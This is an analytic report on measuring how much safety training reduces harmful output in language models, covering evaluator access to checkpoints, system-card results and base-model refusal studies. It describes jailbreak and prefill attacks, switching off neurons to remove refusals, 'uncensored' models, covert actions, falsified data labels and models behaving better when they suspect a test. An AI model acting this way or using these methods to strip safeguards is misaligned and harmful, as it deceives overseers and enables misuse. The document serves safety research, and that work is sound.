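Two examples show that researchers who have both checkpoints also need to know how they are related. One research team wanted to know what instruction tuning had done to OpenAI's models, but declined to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because it couldn't tell whether the two had the same base. Another author attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later learned from several sources that the model had never been trained that way.

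*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, covers six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Researchers could usually prompt the models and often fine-tune them, but they often lacked access to base models, model families and the filters used in the product. They also risked losing their accounts, because a researcher testing harmful requests can look like a customer breaking the rules. That makes even the final model's unsafe rate harder to measure.

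A commenter under *Model access for third-parties* recalls that OpenAI handed out GPT-4's base model "liberally", and that outsiders could get access by sending a message on Slack. Most didn't care to, the commenter says, because it was so much less useful than the finished assistant. The commenter adds that developers don't hand out helpful-only models freely. A second commenter agreed, but said that any non-public model is now harder to get and may need government approval. These are recollections rather than documented terms, but they are plausible, since a helpful-only model is more convenient than a base model for someone who wants help with a harmful task. They also suggest that developers shared base models, which can be used to measure the effect of all post-training, more readily than the helpful-only models needed to isolate the effect of safety training.

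Current academic programmes mainly address cost. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes open to academic or nonprofit researchers in September 2026. Six give credits, two give subscription seats, one gives computing time and one gives a mixture. Credits let a researcher send more prompts to a commercial model, which narrows the margin of error on its unsafe rate but doesn't provide a second version to compare it with. Computing time is more useful here because a researcher can use it to train open models.

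Even an award may not lead to usable access. Lavinda also tracked how her own university handled a 25-seat workspace she had received. The university required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after her request she had an automated ticket but no decision.

The public has access to the finished product and, for some open-weight models, the base model. Olmo 3 is unusual even among open models because its developers released the checkpoints from every training stage.

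| Who has access | Versions on record | Comparison they would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Helpful-only, unprotected and fully safeguarded | Helpful-only and final without filters, which gives D |
| METR, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and "railfree" | Unclear without a definition of "railfree" |
| Evaluators under the EU's code | The version with the fewest mitigations, as appropriate | D if a helpful-only model exists; possibly only the effect of filters if not |
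| Organisations with access to Mythos 5.1 | One underlying model with two sets of safeguards | Effect of the outer safeguards |
| Outsiders with GPT-4's base model, by forum accounts | Base and final | Effect of all post-training |
| Academics with credits or seats | Final product | Final scores only |
| The public | Final product; the base too for some open-weight models | Effect of all post-training, for those open-weight models |

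### Why developers withhold these versions

An unauthorized person who obtained a helpful-only model, or the credentials of an evaluator with access to one, could more easily use any of the model's harmful capabilities. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials and access that continues after an evaluation ends among the security risks of outside testing. Google supported their project, which drew on 39 experts.

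The same list includes theft of the model. Developers spend heavily on training, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result for free. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to a model's internal activations can approximate its weights, and that a rival can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

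Trade secrets are a related worry because a series of checkpoints could reveal which training stages a developer uses and how much each one achieves. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks, and that this has led to disputes and redactions.

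Bucknall and Trager think the cost of computing and staff time may also deter developers from granting access unless outside research benefits them. Sending 200 prompts to an existing helpful-only checkpoint costs very little, though setting up secure access for an outsider costs more. If no such checkpoint exists, the developer has to train one.

These are good reasons not to publish the weights of a helpful-only model, but weaker reasons to refuse every outsider a measurement, because measuring an unsafe rate takes only the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Harrington and Vermeulen observe that a company that controls access can favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. They recommend that an independent body run the access programme.

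### Vetted access and tests run by the developer

Vetted API access protects fairly well against theft of the weights. The evaluator sends prompts and receives answers, and the developer can limit the number of prompts, record who sends them and close the account when the work ends. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Bucknall and Trager proposed reserving the most sensitive access for the most trusted researchers, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. If a developer offered a helpful-only model and the final model on the same API, with the filters off for both, an evaluator could calculate D directly. The remaining danger is misuse by someone on the evaluator's side, which vetting can reduce but not remove.

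A developer that won't accept even this could run the test itself. The evaluator would supply the prompts, the instructions for the judge and the settings, and the developer would return the number of unsafe responses from each version. Bucknall and Trager describe a related proposal from OpenMined, a nonprofit, in which auditors write their code against a mock version of the system and the developer runs it on the real one. The outsiders never handle the dangerous model and don't need to see how the developer made it.

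When the developer runs the test, the evaluator has to trust that it used the checkpoint it named and didn't run the test several times and return the most flattering result, since neither is easy to confirm. The developer also sees the prompts and could train its next model to refuse them. The evaluator could reduce some of these risks by publishing the method in advance and holding back a second set of prompts for later models. But someone independent would still have to be inside the company to check which checkpoint produced the answers.

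### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training and speak to staff. The first company Anthropic named was Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. However, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

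By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Reuters does not list earlier checkpoints or helpful-only models among these exclusions, but does not say that METR can use them either. That presumably depends on whether Anthropic's risk teams can. If METR could run its own prompts through both a helpful-only Claude and the finished one, it could measure D without either model leaving Anthropic.

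OpenAI's terms are more explicit. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators receive "model checkpoints", source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

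OpenAI's commitments therefore cover some earlier checkpoints, but the quoted terms don't name a base or helpful-only model, and the word "selected" leaves OpenAI room to choose. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. With checkpoints from before and after a training stage, it could measure that stage's effect on such behaviour. It could also test the same checkpoints on harmful requests, but that isn't the purpose of the assessment.

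Evaluators may find it harder to publish their results than to get access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish. OpenAI lets Apollo publish unfavourable findings but may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion.

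A developer might regard the helpful-only model's unsafe rate as confidential and still be willing to publish the relative reduction. That would not keep the secret if the final model's rate, measured in the same way, were public. With a final rate of 4% and a relative reduction of 93.3%, anyone could work out the missing figure:

U(without) = 4% / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 60%

To keep the 60% helpful-only rate secret, the developer would also have to withhold the contribution of safety training or publish it only as a range. Publishing "more than 50 points", for instance, would reveal that the helpful-only rate is above 54%, but not its exact value.

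## What developers publish from the checkpoints they keep

Developers that keep a helpful-only model publish some results from it, mostly in system cards, the long reports on testing that they release with a new model. But these tests are usually meant to find out how much harm the model could help cause if it had no safeguards, not to measure what safety training contributes.

### Tests that look for the highest score

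Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the versions Anthropic tested for catastrophic risks: several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with broad safety training, and the release candidate. The unsafe rates of a helpful-only snapshot and the release candidate on the same requests would be enough to calculate D, the contribution of safety training.

Anthropic was asking whether any version of the model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Safety training can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that refuses a question about viruses scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. A helpful-only model is more likely to answer.

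The snapshots turned out to have different strengths. Some did better on tests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic took the cautious course of counting every score that any snapshot achieved, and many of the published results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. If k snapshots score s_1 to s_k, the published figure is

C = max(s_1, …, s_k)

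Readers can't calculate the effect of safety training from this ceiling. The ceiling would be 61% if the helpful-only model scored 61% and the final model 20%, but also if they scored 60% and 61% respectively.

Subtracting the final model's score from the ceiling can overstate the effect of safety training, because the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by chance. Suppose five snapshots are equally capable and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 3.5 points too high on average. That error is on the safe side for a developer deciding how much protection a model needs, but a reader who took the gap between the ceiling and the final model's score as the effect of safety training would find an effect of 3.5 points where there was none.

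Anthropic also checked whether refusals or sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test, had distorted these results. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the card's account of the check. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This check comes close to measuring what safety training does on these tests only if it gives separate refusal rates for the final and helpful-only snapshots, rather than a single rate for the whole mixture.

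### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses the same problem by adjusting scores for refusals. On several biology tests, OpenAI scored the safety-trained model, then recalculated the score with refusals counted as correct answers. The thresholds in the table, which are based on human experts' performance, are the scores at which OpenAI treats a result as a sign of high capability.

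| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 7.33 points | 31% |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 4.01 points | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 26.67 points | 80% |

How refusals are scored decides the result only on the test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a laboratory. Astra's scores there are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers out of 60. To reach 80%, it needed to get at least 10 of those 16 right. It would score 86% overall if it were as accurate on them as on the 44 questions it answered, and about 70% if it guessed among the four options on those 16.

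OpenAI treats the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Testing a helpful-only version of Astra would measure its abilities directly, provided that making that version had not damaged them.

The adjustment also affects comparisons between generations. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater capability. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores could mistake more frequent refusals for greater knowledge.

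The "Difference" column is a rough measure of how much the finished model withholds. It estimates what safety training added only if the same model would have answered every question without that training. The questions are exam questions about dangerous subjects, so the column is weak evidence of how the model responds to the harmful requests users send.

### The influence-campaign test

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) comes closer to a paired result. It describes a test of whether a model could run a political influence operation by itself. In a simulation of several social media platforms, the model had to find phone numbers and email addresses, open accounts, post messages and track the response over a campaign of several weeks. The platforms banned accounts and limited how fast the model could act. The model had to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate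 in one scenario, and find and inflame divisions within a country's population in the other.

Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, using helpful-only models. The published scores are medians from the hardest level, out of a possible 32 points.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
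| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions refused to take part. This is good evidence that safety training, or some other difference between the two versions, stops Claude from doing work it can do. If a refusal scores zero, the gap for Opus 5 is 23.5 points in one scenario and 26 in the other.

The points measure how well a model runs a campaign, not how often it agrees to run one, so those differences aren't values of D. It is also hard to infer real harm from them. Opus 5 earned 26 of the 32 points for polarization, but Anthropic judged that it would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real operation.

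A refusal can prevent more harm in one generation than in the last if the newer model is capable of more. Opus 5's helpful-only version scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 4.8's in one scenario and 2 points higher in the other, so if both finished models always refuse, safety training prevents slightly more harm in Opus 5. The increase may be partly chance, however. Mythos 5 scored half a point higher than Opus 5 in one scenario and 2.5 points lower in the other, and Anthropic doesn't report how much the eight runs varied.

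Nor does Anthropic give a refusal rate for the trained versions, or the number of times it ran them. The number matters even if every run ended in a refusal. After n refusals in n independent runs, the highest rate of compliance that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The value of p is 31% for 8 runs and 6% for 48 runs, the number the helpful-only Opus 5 completed across all scenarios and difficulty levels. "The model refused" could therefore describe quite strong or quite weak evidence.

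### Safeguards that developers can switch off

Another test in the Opus 5 card has nearly everything needed to measure the effect of safety training on refusals. Anthropic gave its programming agent, Claude Code, 61 malicious requests, such as for malware or covert monitoring software, and ran each one ten times. It kept Claude Code's usual system prompt but left out the additional safeguards that may protect the deployed product. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the time and Opus 4.8 refused 89.42%. On 61 sensitive but permitted requests, both models succeeded 99.82% of the time, so the refusals did not come from a general reluctance to help.

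These results include only the safety-trained models. Safety training raised Opus 5's refusal rate by at most 89 points, because the rate without it can't be below zero. The increase could be much smaller, since some helpful-only models still refuse some harmful requests. Anthropic used a helpful-only Opus 5 for the influence-campaign test. Testing it on the malicious requests as well would have taken 610 more responses.

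Both companies do publish comparisons for safeguards they can remove without retraining the model. On requests that suggest a possible eating disorder, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 responded harmlessly 96.89% of the time with no system prompt and 99.67% of the time on Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The failure rate fell by 89%, from 3.11% to 0.33%. This comparison measures the effect of the product's instructions on a model that had already been through safety training.

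OpenAI made a similar comparison in simulated workplaces, where Astra could make purchases, send messages or delete files. The product gives the model a "confirmation policy", an instruction that lists when to ask for approval before acting. Astra produced an unauthorised or otherwise misaligned outcome in 3.4% of cases without the policy and 3.0% with it. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it.

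The results without the policy appear under the heading "Base Model", but this is the fully trained model without that one instruction, not a checkpoint from before post-training.

The policy more than halved Sol's rate, lowering it by 10.8 points, but lowered Astra's by only 0.4. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the instruction had little left to correct. A developer who tested the policy only on Astra might conclude that it was nearly useless.

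### Why the previous model is a poor substitute

The older model's scores appear beside the new one's, but the 15.4-point difference between Sol (18.8%) and Astra (3.4%) reflects more than safety training. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes that range from the mixture of pretraining data to the grading in RL, and Astra is also more capable. Sol had its own safety training, so it can't serve as the version without it.

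The choice of test prompts can exaggerate such a difference. OpenAI built its main benchmarks for chat safety around difficult cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of requests that the older model failed, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, even though they are equally safe.

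OpenAI warns about this effect in its jailbreak test. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to refuse less often. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. That helps show whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't make the test fair to the older models.

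OpenAI ran the chat-safety benchmarks and the jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other system-level safeguards that protect the product, so the results measure the model itself. Testing a helpful-only Astra under the same conditions would give a clean comparison, and the selection of hard prompts would matter less because nobody chose them for being hard for that model.

### OpenAI's experiment with two safety methods

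OpenAI's best published example of a controlled comparison is in the safe-completion study. Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and changed only the kind of safety training.

Refusal training and safe-completion training use different SFT examples as well as different RL rewards. To make each example, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a user's request and the relevant safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge discards unsafe answers. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt before training so that the new model learns to recall and apply it unaided. The refusal model learns either to comply or to refuse, while the safe-completion model can answer in full, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest an alternative.

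Yuan and colleagues tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt from each model. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the responses. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two models were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal gets the lowest score.

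The helpfulness averages include only responses that the grader rated safe. Each model's average therefore comes from a different set of responses, which makes helpfulness harder to compare across models than safety.

A grader that applies the developer's policy may favour a model trained on that policy. To check, Yuan and colleagues had people compare pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without showing them the policy. Three to five reviewers judged each pair. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also had a third fewer responses with the worst safety rating. The grader's and the reviewers' judgments therefore both support safe-completion as the better method for this model.

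Because the experiment has no model without safety training, the reviewers' safety scores of 0.87 for refusal training and 0.90 for safe-completion can only be set against invented scores for one:

| Score without safety training | Contribution of refusal training | Contribution of safe-completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 57 points | 60 points |
| 0.80 | 7 points | 10 points |

If the missing score were 0.30, the choice of method would matter little compared with the decision to do safety training at all. If it were 0.80, safe-completion would contribute over 40% more than refusal training. A high score is possible because the prompts include benign ones that most assistants would answer safely.

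The experiment also compares only one model of each kind. The published error bars are standard errors of the mean, which reflect variation among the graded responses. They don't show how much the scores would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

### Covert actions before and after training

Apollo Research and OpenAI have published a comparison that includes a "before" model, though for a different kind of safety. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is about covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of principles against such behaviour before acting, then used 26 evaluations unlike the training data to compare the models before and after this training.

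| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 points | 97% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 points | 97% |

These differences measure the effect of adding one kind of safety training to models that already had other kinds. They don't show how often o3 would act covertly or help with a harmful request without any safety training.

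The models often recognised in their written reasoning that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model acts covertly in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If training raises the share of cases in which it suspects a test from 20% to 80%, the measured rate changes as follows:

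before: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%
after: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The rate falls by about two-thirds, yet the model behaves exactly as badly as before whenever it thinks the situation is real.

The Astra card shows that the problem persists in newer models. Apollo Research put Astra in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, where it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

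Excluding tasks in which a model shows awareness of being evaluated only partly controls for that awareness. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model had expressed such awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement in this test. The filter would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

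The replay would work equally well for two checkpoints of one model. An evaluator could give both the same conversations up to the same point and compare their next actions task by task.

### What a reader can compute

| Published result | Versions behind it | What a reader can compute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 | Often whichever snapshot scored highest | A ceiling on capability | Scores for each snapshot |
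| Influence campaigns, Opus 5 | Helpful-only and fully trained | Capability held back, if refusals score zero | Refusal rate and number of runs for the trained model |
| Malicious requests to Claude Code, Opus 5 | Fully trained | An upper limit of 89 points on the increase in refusals | Helpful-only refusal rate; unsafe rates |
| Biology tests of Astra | Fully trained | Share of questions on which the model withheld a full answer | The same share without safety training |
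| Safe-completion experiment | Two kinds of safety training | Difference between the methods | A model with neither; repeated training runs |
| Anti-scheming study | Before and after one kind of safety training | Change in covert actions | A way to separate the change from awareness of the test |

Even when a developer publishes a pair of percentages, readers need the number of prompts to judge how precise they are. The Claude Code test has 610 responses but only 61 different malicious requests. If all the responses were independent, the 95% margin on Opus 5's refusal rate would be about 2.5 points either way. If the model did the same thing on all ten attempts at each request, the margin would be about 8 points. Results for each request would show which margin is closer to the truth. A 60-point effect would be clear with either margin, but a 5-point change from one generation to the next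 would not be clear with the larger one.

A reader would also need to know how the developer made the helpful-only version, but Anthropic's descriptions vary. The Opus 4.6 card describes helpful-only snapshots as models with "safeguards and other harmlessness training" removed. The Opus 5 card first describes a version without any safeguards, then, for the influence-campaign test, a variant with "reduced harmlessness training".

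These could all be loose descriptions of the same procedure, but they have different consequences for D. Leftover harmlessness training would make the estimate too small, while training the model to stop refusing could make it too large. To tell which error to expect, a reader would need to know which checkpoint Anthropic started from and what training data it left out or added.

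## How to score a base model, and what its score means

Outsiders who can't get a helpful-only model can often download a base model, at least for open-weight families. Because a base model isn't trained to answer as an assistant, its unsafe rate depends heavily on the text the evaluator puts around each harmful request and on how the judge scores replies that don't answer the request.

### Three ways to prompt a base model

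The simplest way to score a base model is to send it the request alone. If the request is a question about getting into a neighbour's email account, the model may continue it as a forum post, adding that the neighbour's birthday didn't work as the password. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found that base models rarely gave valid responses without training or examples to show them what a response looks like. A low rate of unsafe responses to bare requests may therefore mean only that the model rarely answers anything.

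A second option is to wrap the request in a chat template, the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. An and colleagues found that a template alone made the output relevant to the request, but the answers were much worse than when the prompt also contained sample answers. A base model may also run past the end of its reply and write the user's next message. *SafeEvo* cuts each output at the first point where this happens and deletes any repetition of the prompt at the start. Without the cut, a judge could mark a response unsafe because of something the model wrote as the user.

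The third option is to put a few worked examples before the request. URIAL, a widely used prompt of this kind, contains four requests with answers, including one harmful request that is refused. The examples make a base model behave much more like an assistant without changing its weights. But the refusal also shows the model how to refuse, so the score reflects both the model and the example. Leaving the refusal out also influences the model, because a series of only helpful answers suggests that the assistant always helps. An evaluator can run the test with and without the refusal and report both scores.

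Even an on-topic answer may be too poor to help anyone. If a base model tries to explain how to break into the account but gets every step wrong, a judge who asks whether it would work will rate the answer harmless. *Safety Mid-Training* gives scores for Qwen3 base models of several sizes. The one with 1.7 billion weights averaged 29.8% on tests of general ability and the one with 8 billion averaged 70.3%, yet their unsafe rates were similar, at 30.4% and 25.4%. The smaller model may have attempted harmful requests more often but been less able to fulfil them.

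A simple formula separates some of this out. Let a be the share of harmful requests that draw an on-topic reply, whether a refusal or an answer, and h the share of those replies that give real harmful help. Then

U = a × h

If a base model stays on topic half the time and 60% of its on-topic answers are unsafe (h = 60%), its overall unsafe rate is 30%. An assistant with the same h that always stays on topic has a rate of 60%. Using the base model as the version without safety training would therefore lower the starting rate from 60% to 30%. The evaluator can check how often the base model stays on topic by sending it harmless requests in the same format and counting the usable answers.

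### Refusals, harm and everything else

The two common kinds of judge make opposite errors on off-topic text, which contains neither a refusal nor harmful content. Judges that check for refusals count it as compliance, and judges that check for harm count it as safe.

*SafeEvo* scored the same outputs both ways, so the results can be compared directly. The outputs were responses to 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. One classifier checked the first 150 characters of each response for a refusal, and Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified the response as safe or unsafe. The middle column is 100% minus the refusal rate.

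| Model | Refused | Not refused | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.35% | 44.65% | 48.43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.01% | 38.99% | 32.70% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 35.85% | 64.15% | 42.14% |

Counting only refusals gives a compliance rate of 64% for Mistral, while counting only unsafe responses gives 42%, because at least 35 of its 159 responses were neither refusals nor unsafe. For Llama, the refused and unsafe shares add up to more than 100%, so at least six responses must have been counted as both.

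Some of those six may have opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. An and colleagues' first judge was unreliable partly because of such replies and ones that suggest an alternative without saying no. They wrote a new prompt that made a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reason before it decided. This judge correctly classified 98.33% of 120 test responses, half of which were difficult cases. However, its only categories were refusal and compliance, and a judge for base models needs at least one more, for text that doesn't respond to the request at all.

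The choice of requests can affect the score even more than the choice of judge. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, *SafeEvo* reports unsafe rates for the Qwen-2.5-7B base model of 7.5% on AdvBench, about 34% on HarmBench and 61.5% on the harmful half of XSTest, whose prompts look like harmless ones. A paper could report any of the three as the model's unsafe rate.

### Whether base models refuse

Published accounts seem to conflict on whether base models refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal as a result of fine-tuning, which suggests that base models wouldn't refuse. *SafeEvo* reports that three "pretrained-only" models refused 48.0%, 35.2% and 15.6% of harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) gives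 compliance rates of 0.75 and 0.88 for the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

The first disagreement is mostly about which models the researchers tested. Arditi and colleagues ran their main experiments on 13 chat models, which refused nearly all harmful requests. That is a good reason to think fine-tuning makes refusal reliable, but it doesn't show how often a base model refuses.

The other two sets of results are closer than they look because *SafeEvo* reports refusals and Messenger reports compliance. Messenger searched the first 250 characters of each response for refusal phrases and treated a response without one as compliance. Compliance of 0.75 and 0.88 therefore corresponds to refusal rates of about 25% and 12%, one inside *SafeEvo*'s range and the other just below it. Messenger's test used only 20 prompts, so the 95% margin on the 0.75 is about 19 points either way.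 (A rate of 0.88 isn't possible if each of the 20 responses scores 0 or 1, so partial compliance presumably counted as half.)

Messenger's compliance figures of 75% and 88% may overstate how often the two base models gave harmful help. He used a model's chat template where it had one, but base models often come without one, so these two may have received bare requests. Base models tend to answer bare requests with off-topic text, and some of that text could have been counted as compliance.

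*SafeEvo*'s appendix labels the Mistral model, which has the lowest refusal rate, as the instruction-tuned version. Excluding it leaves only two pretrained-only models, with refusal rates of 35.15% and 48.04%. The appendix also describes a test of 50 prompts, but with one answer per prompt, both rates would have to be multiples of 2%. If there were about 50 prompts, the margin of error on the higher rate would be about 14 percentage points.

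The remaining difference is that Llama-3-8B refused 55% of the HarmBench requests, more than twice the rate implied by Messenger's figure for Llama-3.1-8B. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different requests, and they may have formatted the requests differently, but we can't tell from the published figures which of these matters most. Both sets of results show that base models refuse some harmful requests, but much less reliably than most chat models. One exception in Messenger's data is the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which complied more often than either Llama base model.

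### A distinction that comes before refusal training

A model can refuse selectively only if something inside it differs between harmful and harmless requests. *SafeEvo* cites Zhou and colleagues (2024) as evidence that base models already encode this difference in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *SafeEvo*'s refusal rates also support this. The Llama base model refused 55% of the HarmBench requests but only 0.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, which are worded to resemble harmful ones. The two rates would have been much closer if the model had refused at random.

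An and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning base models on answers without the requests that led to them. The training set had 1,000 ordinary answers and 100, 200 or 500 refusals. The models then refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on refusals matched with their requests, although they needed more examples to do so. They were not noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

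This is good evidence that the models could already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. It isn't conclusive, because the refusals included explanations of the safety rules behind them, which gave the models some information about which requests are harmful, such as those for help breaking into accounts. But the models still had to recognise requests that fell under a rule, which the training never taught them to do.

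*SafeEvo* searches for the neurons that produce refusals. It keeps the weights fixed, gives each neuron in part of the network an on/off switch, and adjusts the switches until a small set of neurons produces refusals by itself and the rest of the model complies. Switching off the selected neurons, less than 1% of the model, nearly eliminated refusals on HarmBench and raised the unsafe rate to 88–91%.

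The comparison with randomly chosen neurons is less clear. Switching off a random set of the same size left Llama's unsafe rate almost unchanged, at 49%. In Qwen it raised the rate from 33% to 64%, more than half the effect of switching off the selected set, so some of the selected set's effect may come from disturbing the model in general. *SafeEvo* also trained only the selected neurons on refusals, which lowered Llama's HarmBench unsafe rate from about 50% to an average of 5.5% over four runs. Training the same number of random neurons lowered it to 20.3%, so refusal can evidently be trained into other neurons too, though less effectively.

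Messenger provides the main evidence on the other side. He ran 16 pairs of similar requests through each model, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home, and measured how far apart the activations were:

separation = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 5.67 |
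| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 8.37 |

If the activations follow bell curves, the best cut-off would sort about 63% of requests correctly at a separation of 0.69 and nearly all of them at 5.67, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Messenger concludes that a model without safety training never learns to represent harmful and benign content in distinct regions.

That conclusion is too strong for 16 pairs and two base models. When he resampled the pairs, the plausible range for the base Llama-3.1-8B reached 2.70. He also measured activations only at the last token of the prompt, where an assistant is about to begin its reply. A base model might carry the same information elsewhere. Still, the gap between the base and tuned versions is large enough that tuning probably strengthened the signal a good deal.

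Another of Messenger's models shows that a strong signal isn't enough to produce refusals. DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, complied with 97% of the harmful requests, even though its separation of 5.45 is almost the same as the original model's. Something had stopped its recognition of harm from leading to refusals.

These results make it more likely that safety training strengthens an existing distinction and connects it to refusal than that it creates the distinction. Safety training's contribution can still be large, because D measures the change in behaviour, and this connection can change behaviour greatly. Other training can also make the connection by accident, as when training on harmless maths transcripts led some base models to refuse. A base model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant made from it would refuse without safety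 examples.

### Safety training inside the base model

Using a base model as the "without" version also assumes that safety training starts after the base model is trained. Developers can start earlier in several ways, and *Beyond Safe Data* describes three.

The most common safety measure in pretraining is to filter harmful documents out of the data, and the paper names the Llama and Qwen teams among those that do it. A filtered base model may give less harmful help because it knows less, even if it never refuses. But a model can sometimes infer what the filter removed. The paper tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, removing every statement that told a reader which drug would cause a given harm. The model could still work some of this out from statements about what each drug does. After fine-tuning, it refused direct requests but gave in to 30.6% of attacks that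 wrote the first words of its reply for it. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

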